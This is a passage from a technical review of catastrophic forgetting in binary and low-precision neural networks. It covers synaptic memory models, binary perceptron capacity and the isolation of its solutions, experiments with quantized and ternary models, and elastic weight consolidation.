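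This large gain from hidden bits depends on a balance between upward and downward updates. If 62.5% of the updates went upwards, the hidden weights would cluster near +127, and fewer than one in 10¹⁴ would be within a step of changing sign. A new memory would leave no visible trace among a million synapses.

### Coupled variables

Benna and Fusi found that the slowest practical power law for forgetting in a synapse is about 1/√t. If each memory's contribution to the weight fades as t^(−k), the variance of the weight is proportional to the sum of t^(−2k) over all past memories. This sum stays finite when k is greater than ½ and grows only logarithmically when k = ½. For smaller k, it grows so fast that the weight would need an enormous range.

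Their synapse produces this decay with a row of hidden variables, which they compare to connected beakers of liquid. The level in the first beaker is the weight. Storing a memory adds or removes liquid there, and the disturbance spreads slowly along the row. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each connecting tube is half as wide, so the later levels change much more slowly. Liquid also flows backwards, so if a brief disturbance lowers the level in the first beaker, the later ones gradually refill it and partly restore the weight that older memories had set.

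The longest timescale grows exponentially with the number of beakers, so a dozen can cover a span of millions of memories. When the number of beakers is matched to the number of synapses, N, the memory lifetime grows as N/log N and the initial signal-to-noise ratio is close to √N. Benna and Fusi estimate that for the roughly 10¹⁴ synapses of a human brain, the gain over earlier bounded models could approach ten-million-fold.

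| Synapse | How the signal-to-noise ratio falls | Growth of lifetime with N |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, fixed q | exponentially | log N |
| Two states, q = e/√N | exponentially, from a start of only 2.7 | √N |
| Cascade | about t^(−3/4), then exponentially | N^(2/3) over the simulated range |
| Coupled variables | about 1/√t, then exponentially | N/log N |
| Unbounded total | equally for all memories, as their number grows | N |

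In the simulations, each variable of the coupled-variable synapse, including the visible weight, typically had 20 to 50 levels, so the synapse is not binary. The slower variables needed fewer levels, and the slowest needed only two. Since the visible weight has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, reading only its sign should reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by only about a fifth, as with the unbounded total. The hidden variables would still take up memory on the device. Benna and Fusi later applied the approach to chips that learn as they run. *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables* describes their synapses, which are built from low-precision variables and have a capacity that still grows almost linearly with the number of synapses per neuron.

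The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes. But its performance drops drastically when strengthening and weakening are out of balance, or when the system has leaks larger than the small one built into the last beaker.

### From random memories to tasks

All of these lifetimes assume random, independent memories that, on average, push each synapse up as often as down. Zenke and Laborieux point out that in deep learning, however, weight updates are unbalanced and memories are correlated. They suggest this as a possible reason why the cascade model has had little success in deep networks.

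Correlation between updates changes what counts as one memory. An epoch of permuted MNIST with batches of 100 images has 600 updates. Suppose a two-state weight changes with probability q = 0.01 at each update, and task A pushes it towards +1 every time. After one epoch, the probability that the weight is +1 is at least 99.8%. Repetition has made up for the weak initial trace, which is the main drawback of a small q. But if task B then pushes just as consistently towards -1, only 0.24% of such weights are still +1 after its first epoch. The formula's 230 memories would be 230 unrelated updates, which is less than half an epoch, while consistent updates can erase a whole task in one epoch.

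Not every weight will receive such consistent updates. A chain of hidden values strongly protects a weight when task B's gradients keep changing direction, because the updates are then more like the random memories in the theory, but it only delays the flip when the gradients agree. If the tasks are similar, training on the second also refreshes part of the first. Predicting forgetting in a real network with the lifetime formulas therefore requires measuring how consistent each weight's updates are.

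The ideal observer is a further idealization, because a network has to produce the right output from its weights and never compares them with a stored pattern. Benna and Fusi found that their scaling laws held in a single-layer classifier and a Hopfield-type network, but the patterns were again random.

Some evidence from deep learning suggests that the mechanism can work outside these assumptions. Zenke and Laborieux describe experiments from 2018 in which Kaplanis and colleagues used coupled-variable synapses in a deep reinforcement-learning network that alternated between two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling blocks. This network relearned each game faster than the control, which could not relearn pole balancing at all after learning to catch. The coupled-variable synapses also let the network learn pole balancing without the usual store of past examples to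 replay, whereas ordinary synapses failed at every learning rate tested.

Relearning speed is a weak test of memory, since a network can relearn a game quickly even after forgetting how to play it. Both games were small, and Zenke and Laborieux consider it an open question whether the approach scales to harder ones. The visible weights in the coupled-variable model are also graded, so these experiments do not test binary weights. Laborieux and colleagues devised a separate rule for those, inspired by the cascade model.

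## How binary weights shrink and split the set of solutions

A network can learn task B without forgetting task A only if some setting of its weights solves both. Restricting the weights to +1 and -1 leaves fewer of these settings. It also tends to scatter them, so that small changes to the weights no longer lead from one to another. Researchers understand both effects best in the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights and one output unit.

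### Capacity for random patterns

A perceptron with N inputs has N weights and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A random pattern consists of N inputs and a desired output, each +1 or -1 with equal probability. A solution is a setting of the weights that gives the desired output for every pattern. The capacity of a large perceptron is the number of random patterns per weight below which solutions almost certainly exist and above which they almost certainly do not.

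Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the capacity is 2 with continuous weights. For binary weights, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated a capacity of about 0.833 in 1989.

Suppose a perceptron has 1,000 weights and has to learn two tasks of 600 random patterns each. It can learn either task alone, since the limit is 2,000 patterns with continuous weights and about 833 with binary weights. Together the tasks have 1,200 patterns, which is too many only for binary weights. A binary perceptron that learns the second task perfectly must therefore misclassify some patterns from the first, whatever the training rule and even if it trains on both tasks at once.

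Binary weights cannot store more than one random pattern per weight. N weights have 2^N possible settings, and each setting has a 50% chance of giving the desired output for a given pattern. The expected number of solutions for M patterns is therefore 2^(N−M), which falls below 1 once M exceeds N. The true capacity is lower because rare sets of patterns with enormous numbers of solutions raise this average. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, for example, the expected number of solutions is 2^100, but a typical set of patterns has none.

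Exceeding the capacity need not cause catastrophic forgetting, however, because a solution must get every pattern right, while tests of forgetting measure accuracy. Extending the count to weight settings with a few errors gives a minimum of about 30 errors on the 1,200 patterns, or 2.5%, which is optimistic for the same reason as before. A setting that stores 830 of the patterns and gets half of the other 370 right by chance makes about 185 errors, or 15%. The best binary setting therefore makes between about 30 and 185 errors, and a much larger loss on the first task would have to come from the training rather than the capacity.

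Binary weights store about 13 times as many patterns per bit of memory as 32-bit weights. A binary weight stores 0.833 patterns in one bit, while a 32-bit weight stores two, or about 0.06 per bit. But a perceptron has one weight per input, so it can use the saved memory for extra weights only if the patterns also have more inputs. A network with hidden layers can use it for more units.

Real tasks differ from random patterns because their labels follow rules. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) also covers patterns labelled by a second binary perceptron, the "teacher". Above about 1.245 patterns per weight, the teacher's weights are the only solution, but they remain a solution however many patterns there are. One set of weights can therefore solve two tasks with the same underlying rule, even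 when the number of patterns is far beyond the capacity for random patterns.

### Proving the binary threshold

Krauth and Mézard used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. Mathematicians needed more than three decades to confirm the resulting figure. In the late 1990s, Kim and Roche, and independently Talagrand, could show only that the capacity was below 0.996. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), who describe these earlier results in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, lowered the upper bound to 0.847.

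Ding and Sun (2018) proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* that the capacity is at least the predicted value, assuming that an explicit function has its maximum at zero. (Physicists call a binary perceptron an "Ising perceptron".) Huang (2024) proved the matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, under a similar assumption about a function of two variables.

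Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both assumptions with computer calculations that strictly bound rounding errors. This completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The result holds for inputs of +1 and -1 and for normally distributed inputs.

### Three weights and two tasks

The second effect of binary weights, the scattering of solutions, appears with as few as three weights. Suppose task A requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ to be positive, and task B requires w₁ − w₂ − w₃ to be positive. The table gives both sums for all eight settings of the weights.

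| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Task A's sum | Task B's sum |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 3 | -1 |
| (+, +, -) | 1 | 1 |
| (+, -, +) | 1 | 1 |
| (+, -, -) | -1 | 3 |
| (-, +, +) | 1 | -3 |
| (-, +, -) | -1 | -1 |
| (-, -, +) | -1 | -1 |
| (-, -, -) | -3 | 1 |

Task A alone has four solutions, all connected through (+, +, +) by flipping one weight at a time. Task B also has four, connected in the same way through (+, -, -). Only (+, +, -) and (+, -, +) solve both tasks. They are two flips apart, so flipping any one weight in either of them breaks at least one task.

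With continuous weights, the common solutions are the points where w₁ is greater than |w₂ + w₃|. They form a single convex region, so a straight line between any two solutions contains only solutions. For example, both sums stay at 1 along the line from (1, 1, -1) to (1, -1, 1), whose midpoint is (1, 0, 0).

This difference can affect sequential training. Suppose training on task A has ended at (1, 1, 1). Training on task B's example then raises w₁ and lowers w₂ and w₃ by equal amounts, so continuous weights move to (1 + t, 1 − t, 1 − t). These weights solve task B once t exceeds 1/3, and they still solve task A until t reaches 3. If training stops as soon as the network solves task B, the network therefore still solves task A.

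In a binary network with straight-through training, the outcome depends on the hidden weights. If w₂ and w₃ have equal hidden weights, both binary weights flip in the same step, and the network ends at (+, -, -), which solves task B but not task A. If one hidden weight is closer to zero, its binary weight flips first and the network reaches a solution to both tasks.

### Why most solutions are isolated

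In a large binary perceptron, almost every solution is at least as isolated as the two in this example, and usually far more isolated. In *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, Huang and Kabashima (2014) used the replica method to count the solutions at each distance (the number of weights that differ) from a typical one. They found no other solutions within a distance proportional to N, and this minimum distance grew with the number of patterns.

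Flipping a single weight in a solution is very unlikely to give another solution, because every weight takes part in classifying every pattern, and some patterns are always close to being misclassified. Consider a network with 600 patterns and 1,001 weights, an odd number so that no weighted sum can be zero. If the sums follow a bell curve, except that all have the right sign, about 30 patterns will have a sum only 1 away from zero. Flipping a weight moves each of these sums by 2, in the wrong direction about half the time. The chance that a given flip leaves all 30 correctly classified is about one in a billion, so the chance that any of the 1,001 possible flips gives another solution is about one in a million.

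Flipping several weights at once offers many more combinations, but it also disturbs more patterns. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that the disturbance outweighs the extra combinations up to some fixed fraction of the weights. As N grows, the share of solutions with another solution within that distance shrinks to zero, whatever the number of patterns per weight. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, had earlier proved, under an assumption, that solutions are isolated in a more tractable variant where each sum has to be close to zero. The original perceptron was harder because its typical number of solutions is far below the average. Gong and Li's general proof got around this obstacle by treating the number of patterns as random, a step that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, proposed.

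### Rare dense clusters

Huang and Kabashima argued that binary perceptrons are hard to train because their solutions are isolated from one another. A search that flips a few weights at a time cannot move from one solution to another, and it tends to get stuck at settings that misclassify a few patterns. Training a binary perceptron is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

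Yet several simple algorithms already solved large random instances. Baldassi and colleagues list four that reach between 0.69 and 0.75 patterns per weight in time roughly proportional to the input size. Two of them use only small discrete numbers and simple local updates.

To find out how this was possible, Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution that the algorithms had found and flipped weights at random, accepting only flips that led to another solution. These walks reached distances from the starting point proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. The number of solutions around the starting point also grew exponentially with N.

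The earlier calculation had missed these solutions because it counted every solution equally, so the far more numerous isolated ones dominated the result. Baldassi and colleagues repeated it, counting solutions more heavily if they had many others nearby. They found clusters at every load below the capacity, with cores almost as dense as if there were no patterns to satisfy. Above about 0.77 patterns per weight, the calculation became unreliable, and they suspected that the large connected structure around the cores breaks up there.

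These results came from the replica method and simulations. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, then proved that a large cluster exists when there are few enough patterns per weight. Single flips connect all of its solutions, and some of them differ in nearly every weight. The proof also provides an algorithm for reaching the cluster:

1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily.
2. Pick out the patterns that most need correcting.
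3. Set the next block of weights by a majority vote among those patterns.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with fewer patterns each time.

Abbe and colleagues also showed that almost all solutions with a larger margin lie in sizeable clusters. In these solutions every sum is well away from zero, so some weights can flip without causing any misclassification, much as a full-precision network at a flat minimum tolerates small weight changes.

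### What algorithms can find

Even when a solution exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it. Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, gave an efficient algorithm that provably succeeds up to 0.1 patterns per weight. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, raised the proven figure to 0.327 with an algorithm that sets the weights one at a time and never revises them. They also proved that no algorithm of this kind succeeds reliably above 0.367. They call such algorithms "online", which here refers to a sequence of weights, not of tasks.

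| Patterns per weight | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | The algorithm of Li, Schramm and Zhou finds a solution | Proof |
| Up to 0.327 | The algorithm of Jo and Lee finds a solution | Proof |
| Above 0.367 | No algorithm that fixes the weights one at a time succeeds reliably | Proof |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | The best practical algorithms reach their limits | Simulation |
| About 0.77 | The structure around the dense cores may break up | Replica method |
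| 0.833 | Binary solutions run out | Proof |
| 2 | Continuous solutions run out | Proof |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.833 matters for joint training. Suppose two tasks have 0.4 random patterns per weight each. Practical algorithms can solve either task alone. Together the tasks have 0.8 patterns per weight, so common solutions exist, but those algorithms would probably fail to find one even with all the data. Joint training may therefore underestimate what a binary network could achieve. With continuous weights, 0.8 is well below the capacity, and standard methods find a solution easily because the region of solutions is convex.

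Proofs from 2026 support the idea that algorithms succeed by finding the rare clusters. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, studied algorithms that fix the weights one at a time. Near the end of a run, the weights already set are compatible with at most one isolated solution. To reach it, the algorithm would have to choose every remaining weight correctly without knowing the inputs that later weights will multiply, and the chance of doing so shrinks to zero as N grows.

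*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable algorithm, one whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.84. Gong and Li add that a stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution will almost never find an isolated one.

None of these proofs covers every efficient algorithm, and isolation does not always make a problem hard. Gong and Li point to random systems of equations in binary arithmetic. The solutions of these systems can be just as isolated, yet the elimination method taught in school algebra finds them quickly.

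### More levels and more weights

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision*, a 2016 follow-up by the same group as the 2015 study, reports that most solutions remain isolated even when weights have several discrete values, but that dense regions still exist. In the three-weight example, allowing weights of zero adds (1, 0, 0) as a third common solution, but moving any one weight by a single level in any of the three solutions still breaks a task.

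The choice of weight levels can matter as well as their number. In *Effect of Weight Quantization on Learning Models by Typical Case Analysis*, Kashiwamura, Sakata and Imaizumi (2024) analysed a linear model with rounded weights. When the levels were few and widely spaced, sets of levels that excluded zero, as binary weights do, led to unstable conditions with exponentially many local minima, while sets that included zero did not.

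Adding more weights may be more effective. An overparameterized network has far more weights than it needs to fit its data, so it is well below capacity, in the range where large clusters exist. Baldassi and colleagues trained a multilayer binary network with about 10 million weights on MNIST. The network fitted the whole training set and misclassified 1.25% of unseen images. Random walks again suggested that its solution belonged to a large, dense cluster.

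With 60,000 training images, that network had about 0.006 images per weight. Ten permuted MNIST tasks would raise the figure to 0.06, still far below the perceptron's limit. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the perceptron's capacity does not apply to multi-layer networks and digit labels are not random. Binary networks may also need more spare weights than full-precision ones. Kashiwamura and colleagues found that rounding in their linear model delayed the point at which extra weights start to reduce overfitting.

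The proofs about capacity, isolation and clusters concern perceptrons with random patterns. For deep networks, the evidence consists of experiments like the one on MNIST, and Abbe and colleagues leave open whether connected clusters play a similar role there. The proofs also don't cover task sequences, since the perceptron has to satisfy all its patterns at once. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an exception among theoretical studies because it analyses a binary perceptron that learns from two teachers in turn.

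The geometry suggests that the solution found for the first task could affect how much the network forgets. Any solution common to tasks A and B is also a solution of A, so if training on A ends at an isolated solution, any common solution differs from it in a sizeable fraction of the weights, and flipping the first few of these makes the network fail on A. If training ends in a dense cluster, the network might be able to move through other solutions of A until it reaches one that also solves B. The second case should be the usual one, because efficient algorithms seem to end up in clusters. But B's patterns eliminate some of the cluster's solutions, and the remaining ones may no longer be connected.

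## Do binary networks forget more in practice?

In the closest direct comparison, binary networks with straight-through training forgot more than full-precision networks with plain gradient descent. But about half of the difference in their scores already existed on a single task, and the networks differed in more than their weights. Studies of reduced-precision language models give mixed results, and most do not test one-bit weights or task sequences.

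### A thousand tasks in a row

In their 1,000-task permuted MNIST test, Cottart and colleagues trained each 100-unit network on every training image once per task, one image at a time, for 60,000 updates per task and 60 million in all. At the end, the binary network with straight-through training averaged 29.35% accuracy on the five most recent tasks, and the full-precision network with gradient descent averaged 66.64%.

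The 37-point gap combines weaker initial learning, lost plasticity and forgetting, which can be roughly separated using the published figures. MMRR, the inverse of the gap between a network's best and latest accuracy, was 9.32 for the binary network and 43.50 for the full-precision one, so by the end their accuracy on new tasks was 10.7 and 2.3 points below their best. If single-task accuracy (the first row below) stands in for the best accuracy, the binary network scored about 67% on the thousandth task and the full-precision network about 94%. The rest of the shortfall in the five-task averages is then due to forgetting the previous four tasks.

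| Percentage points | Binary | Full precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single task | 77.6 | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| Lost plasticity by the end | −10.7 | −2.3 | 8.4 |
| Forgetting within the last five tasks | −37.5 | −27.1 | 10.4 |
| Average accuracy on the last five tasks | 29.4 | 66.6 | 37.3 |

Half of the gap therefore comes from weaker learning, which is unrelated to the length of the sequence. Forgetting accounts for only 10 points, but the binary network also had less accuracy to lose. These averages imply that accuracy on the four earlier tasks was about 20% in the binary network and 60% in the full-precision one, compared with 10% by chance. If both networks had learned those tasks as well as the thousandth, the binary network kept less than a fifth of its gain above chance, and the full-precision network kept three fifths.

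The binary network's backward transfer, −56.9 points, fits this estimate. If its accuracy on old tasks fell to chance, its accuracy right after learning each task must have averaged about 67%. Cottart and colleagues attribute the network's loss of plasticity to hidden weights that keep growing during long training.

Adding hidden units did not close the gap. With 2,000 hidden units, the binary network averaged 47.39% on the last five tasks and the full-precision network 90.61%. Lost plasticity was now small, at 2.6 and 0.9 points respectively. The results for these wider networks include no single-task accuracies, but they still allow bounds on the effect of forgetting. If the wide binary network's best accuracy was at least as high as the narrow one's single-task accuracy, forgetting lowered its five-task average by at least 27 points. Forgetting lowered the full-precision network's average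 by at most 9 points, since no accuracy can exceed 100%. Forgetting could then account for most of the gap between the wide networks.

The wide binary network also scored lower than the narrow full-precision one, despite having 20 times as many weights. Its trained weights would take up about five eighths as much storage as the narrow network's, since each uses one bit instead of 32. At least with straight-through training, the extra weights did not make up for the lower precision.

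These results don't establish that binary weights caused the extra forgetting, because the networks also differed in their activations and optimizers. One side experiment suggests that activations don't always matter much. MESU, a full-precision method that learns a mean and a spread for every weight, averaged 93.5% on the last five of 100 tasks with ordinary activations and 92.4% with activations limited to 0 and 1. But MESU is designed to retain old knowledge, so the change might affect plain gradient descent differently. The training rule clearly matters, since BiMU did far better on the same last five tasks with binary weights.

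### Twelve tasks in robot vision

Cottart and colleagues also used OpenLORIS-Object, a set of images that robots might see as they move around a home or office. The network had to recognize the same 18 kinds of object in all 12 tasks. The tasks covered changes in lighting, partly hidden objects, corrupted pixels and cluttered backgrounds, each at three levels of difficulty. A large pretrained network with fixed weights turned each image into 25,088 numbers, or features. Only a single layer on top of it learned, again in one pass.

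That layer had no hidden units, so differences in hidden activations could not affect the comparison. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on all 12 tasks after training on the last one. In the runs with fewer features, the layer received a fixed random subset of the features.

| Features | Binary, straight-through | Full precision, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 52.88 | 62.31 |
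| 8,192 | 79.12 | 86.27 |
| 8,192, standardized | 77.69 | 92.31 |
| 25,088 | 83.79 | 88.04 |

With all 25,088 features, backward transfer was −7.9 points for the binary layer and −5.2 for the full-precision one. Adding back the forgetting gives the accuracy right after each task: 91.0% for the binary layer and 92.8% for the full-precision one. The binary layer therefore learned nearly as well, and more than half of the final gap of about 4 points came from forgetting. The 2.7-point difference in backward transfer was larger than the standard deviation across the binary runs, which was 1.6 points.

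Standardizing the features, which gives each one the same average and spread, raised full-precision accuracy by 6 points but did not help the binary layer. The gap between them grew from 7 to nearly 15 points. Cottart and colleagues note that standardization requires statistics from the whole training set, which a device learning from a stream does not have. A comparison on raw features is therefore more realistic for such a device, but it may understate what full-precision weights can do.

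### Language models that forgot less at lower precision

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, report the opposite pattern. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on eight language-understanding datasets, then on school mathematics problems, then on computer code. They ran this sequence with the weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 16-bit model started best, with 74.4% on language understanding, and the 8-bit and 4-bit models were at most 5 points behind in isolated tests. But without replay, the 16-bit model lost about 30 points on language understanding over the next two stages, while the lower-precision models, especially the 4-bit one, kept substantially more.

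The 4-bit model also learned the last task better, solving 40% of the programming problems compared with 20% for the 16-bit model. With a replay store of 20% of the old data, the difference in language understanding nearly vanished (79.0% for the 4-bit model and 77.9% for the 16-bit model). After the mathematics stage, even a store of 0.1% raised language understanding accuracy from 45% to 65%.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that rounding adds noise to training, which keeps the model from fitting each new task too closely and steers it towards flatter minima. They did not test this. They also did not repeat any run with a different random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their account of replay is inconsistent. In the abstract, they report that the lower-precision models needed less replay than the 16-bit one, but in the conclusion they describe the lower-precision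 models as highly sensitive to the amount of replay.

A more basic problem is that the team froze the low-precision weights and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, at higher precision. The experiment therefore shows how adapters behave on top of a low-precision model, but not whether low-precision weights forget less when training changes them.

*Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because training there adapted the weights to 8-bit rounding. During continued training on web text, the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a language model with a billion parameters forgot equally. The amount of forgetting depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the 16-bit model ended with 26.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. At a tenth of that rate,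 it scored 43.4%. These results may not carry over to binary weights, which have only two possible values, whereas an 8-bit weight has up to 256.

Coarse rounding can also erase small later updates and so restore old behaviour. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) explain this effect in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* for 4-bit models trained to forget particular texts.

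### Ternary models that lose facts during training

Ternary weights, which can be −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, are the closest thing to binary weights in most current work on language models. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured how many facts models with ternary weights store. They invented biographies of up to two million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Because they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate from a model's loss how many bits it had learned.

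They trained models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more people to learn. The standard schedule lowered the learning rate gradually throughout the run. An alternative held it at its peak for the first 90% of the run and then lowered it. The table shows how much the ternary models stored, as a percentage of what a 16-bit model of the same size stored under the standard schedule.

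| Parameters | Gradual decrease | Late decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 36.4 | – |
| 10 million | 23.5 | 25.7 |
| 25 million | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| 50 million | 5.8 | 24.7 |

The late decrease removed the decline with size. A fixed limit on what ternary weights can hold would not depend on the schedule in this way. During training, the larger models first stored many more facts and then, by this measure, lost most of them before the run ended.

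The loss came from spending too long at moderately low learning rates. Paudel and Sheshappanavar took 25-million-parameter models that had not collapsed and continued training them at fixed rates. All eight runs at rates from 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed, after another 170 to 410 passes through the full set of biographies. Runs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ or above did not collapse. Training collapsed models for 250 more passes at a safe rate did not restore their measured capacity. The gradual schedule keeps a model in the dangerous range for about 230 passes, compared with about 23 for the late decrease.

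The ternary weights may not have caused the collapse. The researchers logged how often these weights changed value and found nothing unusual when the collapse began. They traced the collapse to the output layer, which had 4-bit weights in all the low-precision models. The weights there that predict the month of birth kept growing, although the models never learned to predict the month better than chance. When the researchers removed the month from the biographies, or made it predictable from the person's first name, the collapse did not occur.

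How much the models forgot is also unclear. In 11 collapsed checkpoints, only the predictions of the month had become worse. One of them gave the correct month such low probabilities that its loss on the month was 9.07, compared with 2.48 for an even guess among 12 months. The capacity measure adds up all the attributes, so this excess loss lowers the total by 9.5 bits per person, or about 0.39 bits per parameter. Ternary models that had not collapsed stored only 0.34 to 0.43 bits per parameter in total. Confident errors about the month alone could therefore cancel out most of the facts the model still knew. When the researchers kept the month from cancelling out other attributes, the figure for 50 million parameters rose from 5.8% to 10.9%.

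One of three 16-bit runs with 50 million parameters also collapsed, 70% of the way through training. One of two ternary runs collapsed even with a 16-bit output layer and input embedding. Paudel and Sheshappanavar suggest that low precision makes an existing instability easier to trigger. Each model trained on a single dataset and kept seeing all of it, so there was no earlier task to forget. The study is a warning about training ternary models, but it has little bearing on whether a second task would overwrite a first.

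### Binary networks on small devices

Engineers who put binary networks on small devices usually avoid the problem by leaving most of the binary weights unchanged. In *On-Device Learning with Binary Neural Networks*, Vorabbi, Maltoni and Santi (2023) froze all of a pretrained binary network except its output layer, which they trained at higher precision. The device trained a temporary set of output weights on each new batch of data, then merged it into a permanent set by a weighted average, giving more weight to classes it had already seen often. The networks learned little in several tests with 8-bit updates, but matched floating-point training with 16-bit updates.

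A year later, Vorabbi, Maltoni and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling On-device Continual Learning with Binary Neural Networks*, added latent replay, in which the device stores the activations that old images produced at a layer partway through the network, instead of the images themselves. Activations in a binary network can take one bit each, so the store needs 32 times less memory than with floating-point numbers. In one test, on photographs of household objects, a store of 1,500 examples needed about 2.4 megabytes instead of 75. Accuracy was slightly lower than with floating-point activations, and clearly higher than when only the output layer learned.

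In the version that used the fewest resources, the binary weights stayed frozen here too. After the layer that supplied the stored activations, one of the networks had 9.5 million binary weights and about 36,000 others. Only the others were trained, with 16-bit updates. Because the binary weights didn't change, this version's good results don't show how much a network forgets when its binary weights are trained on a sequence of tasks.

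Basso-Bert, Molnos and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks*, went further and trained binary weights on new classes. They also removed the real-valued layers that most binary networks keep at the input, at the output and for normalization. On the same household objects, their 3-megabit network with latent replay, which stores activations, performed about as well as earlier replay methods had with a conventional 352-megabit network. When it replayed stored images instead, it did better than those methods with a replay store 1.8 times smaller.

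In tests on CIFAR-100, replaying stored activations gave higher final accuracy than replaying stored images when memory was below about 25 megabits, because more examples fitted. With more memory, replaying images was better because the early layers could keep learning. Replaying activations requires those layers to stay fixed, which helped the network retain old classes but made it slower to adapt to new ones.

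The 3 megabits cover only the finished network. During training, Basso-Bert and colleagues also kept a full-precision hidden weight for each binary weight, as in straight-through training. The networks they compared differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison shows that replay can make a small binary network competitive, but not how much either network would forget without replay. Much of this field has the same limitation. According to *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025), most work on continual learning with binary networks relies on replay, which adds to the memory a device needs.

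### What lower precision causes by itself

No study published in 2026 seems to have trained one-bit or ternary language models on a sequence of separate tasks. The nearest equivalent, *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used 4-bit models. It added a full-precision correction to each weight and trained only these corrections, keeping each one small enough that rounding would give back the original weight. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned in its first task. Replaying some of the earlier material raised this to 84.8%.

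Without replay, the model forgot even though its 4-bit weights stayed the same, apart from one weight in 1.4 billion in some runs, so the forgetting must have come from the full-precision corrections. But replay did not preserve plasticity. In one series of six tasks with replay, the score on a newly learned task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last, although the model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned in each earlier task.

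The clearest effect of low precision appears immediately, without training on a second task. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded a finished 16-bit model to 8 bits, it stored about 1.7 bits of facts per parameter. At 4 bits it stored 0.14, and at 3 bits or with ternary weights it stored no measurable amount. Further training with ternary weights did not save the old knowledge. About 90% of it was gone after 25 passes through the data, and the model ended up storing no more than one trained with ternary weights from the start.

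The robot-vision test with all 25,088 features is the best-controlled evidence on forgetting across a task sequence, and its binary layer forgot 2.7 points more. The thousand-task test suggests a much larger effect, but part of it could come from the activations or the optimizer. Both tests used straight-through training without any protection for old tasks, so they show how the standard method performs but not how well binary weights could retain old tasks under a training rule designed to protect them.

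## Making important binary weights harder to flip

In straight-through training, a gradient of a given size moves a hidden weight equally far whether or not an old task depends on that weight. Consolidation needs an estimate of how much each weight matters. The best-known estimates, from 2016 and 2017, were designed for full-precision networks. Laborieux and colleagues later built a rule for binary networks that uses the hidden weight itself as the estimate.

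### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation from Bayes' rule. They treated training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For two independent datasets A and B,

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information from task A is therefore in the middle term, the probability of each setting of the weights given task A's data. A network that kept this distribution could train for both tasks without storing task A's data.

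The exact distribution is far too complex to compute for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value aᵢ that training on A had found. The curve is narrow if the Fisher information Fᵢ is large:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂wᵢ)²

Here x is an input from task A and y is an output drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. A large Fᵢ means that the predictions are sensitive to the weight. Taking minus the logarithm of the bell curves turns them into a quadratic penalty, so training on task B minimizes

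L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for more important weights. The number λ sets how much the old task counts. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information equals the curvature, so with λ = 1 the penalty approximates the term ½ dᵀHd that governs forgetting. Computing the Fisher information requires only first derivatives.

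The approximation ignores interactions between weights, which matter in the earlier two-weight model. Task A has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², training on it ends at (1, 1), and task B has the loss w₁². The curvature along each weight is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². Minimizing the penalty plus task B's loss gives (0.5, 1), with an error of 0.25 on each task, which is no better than stopping halfway through training on B. A penalty that used the whole table H would be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and training would find (0, 2), which solves both tasks. Penalizing each weight separately helps most when the tasks depend on different weights.

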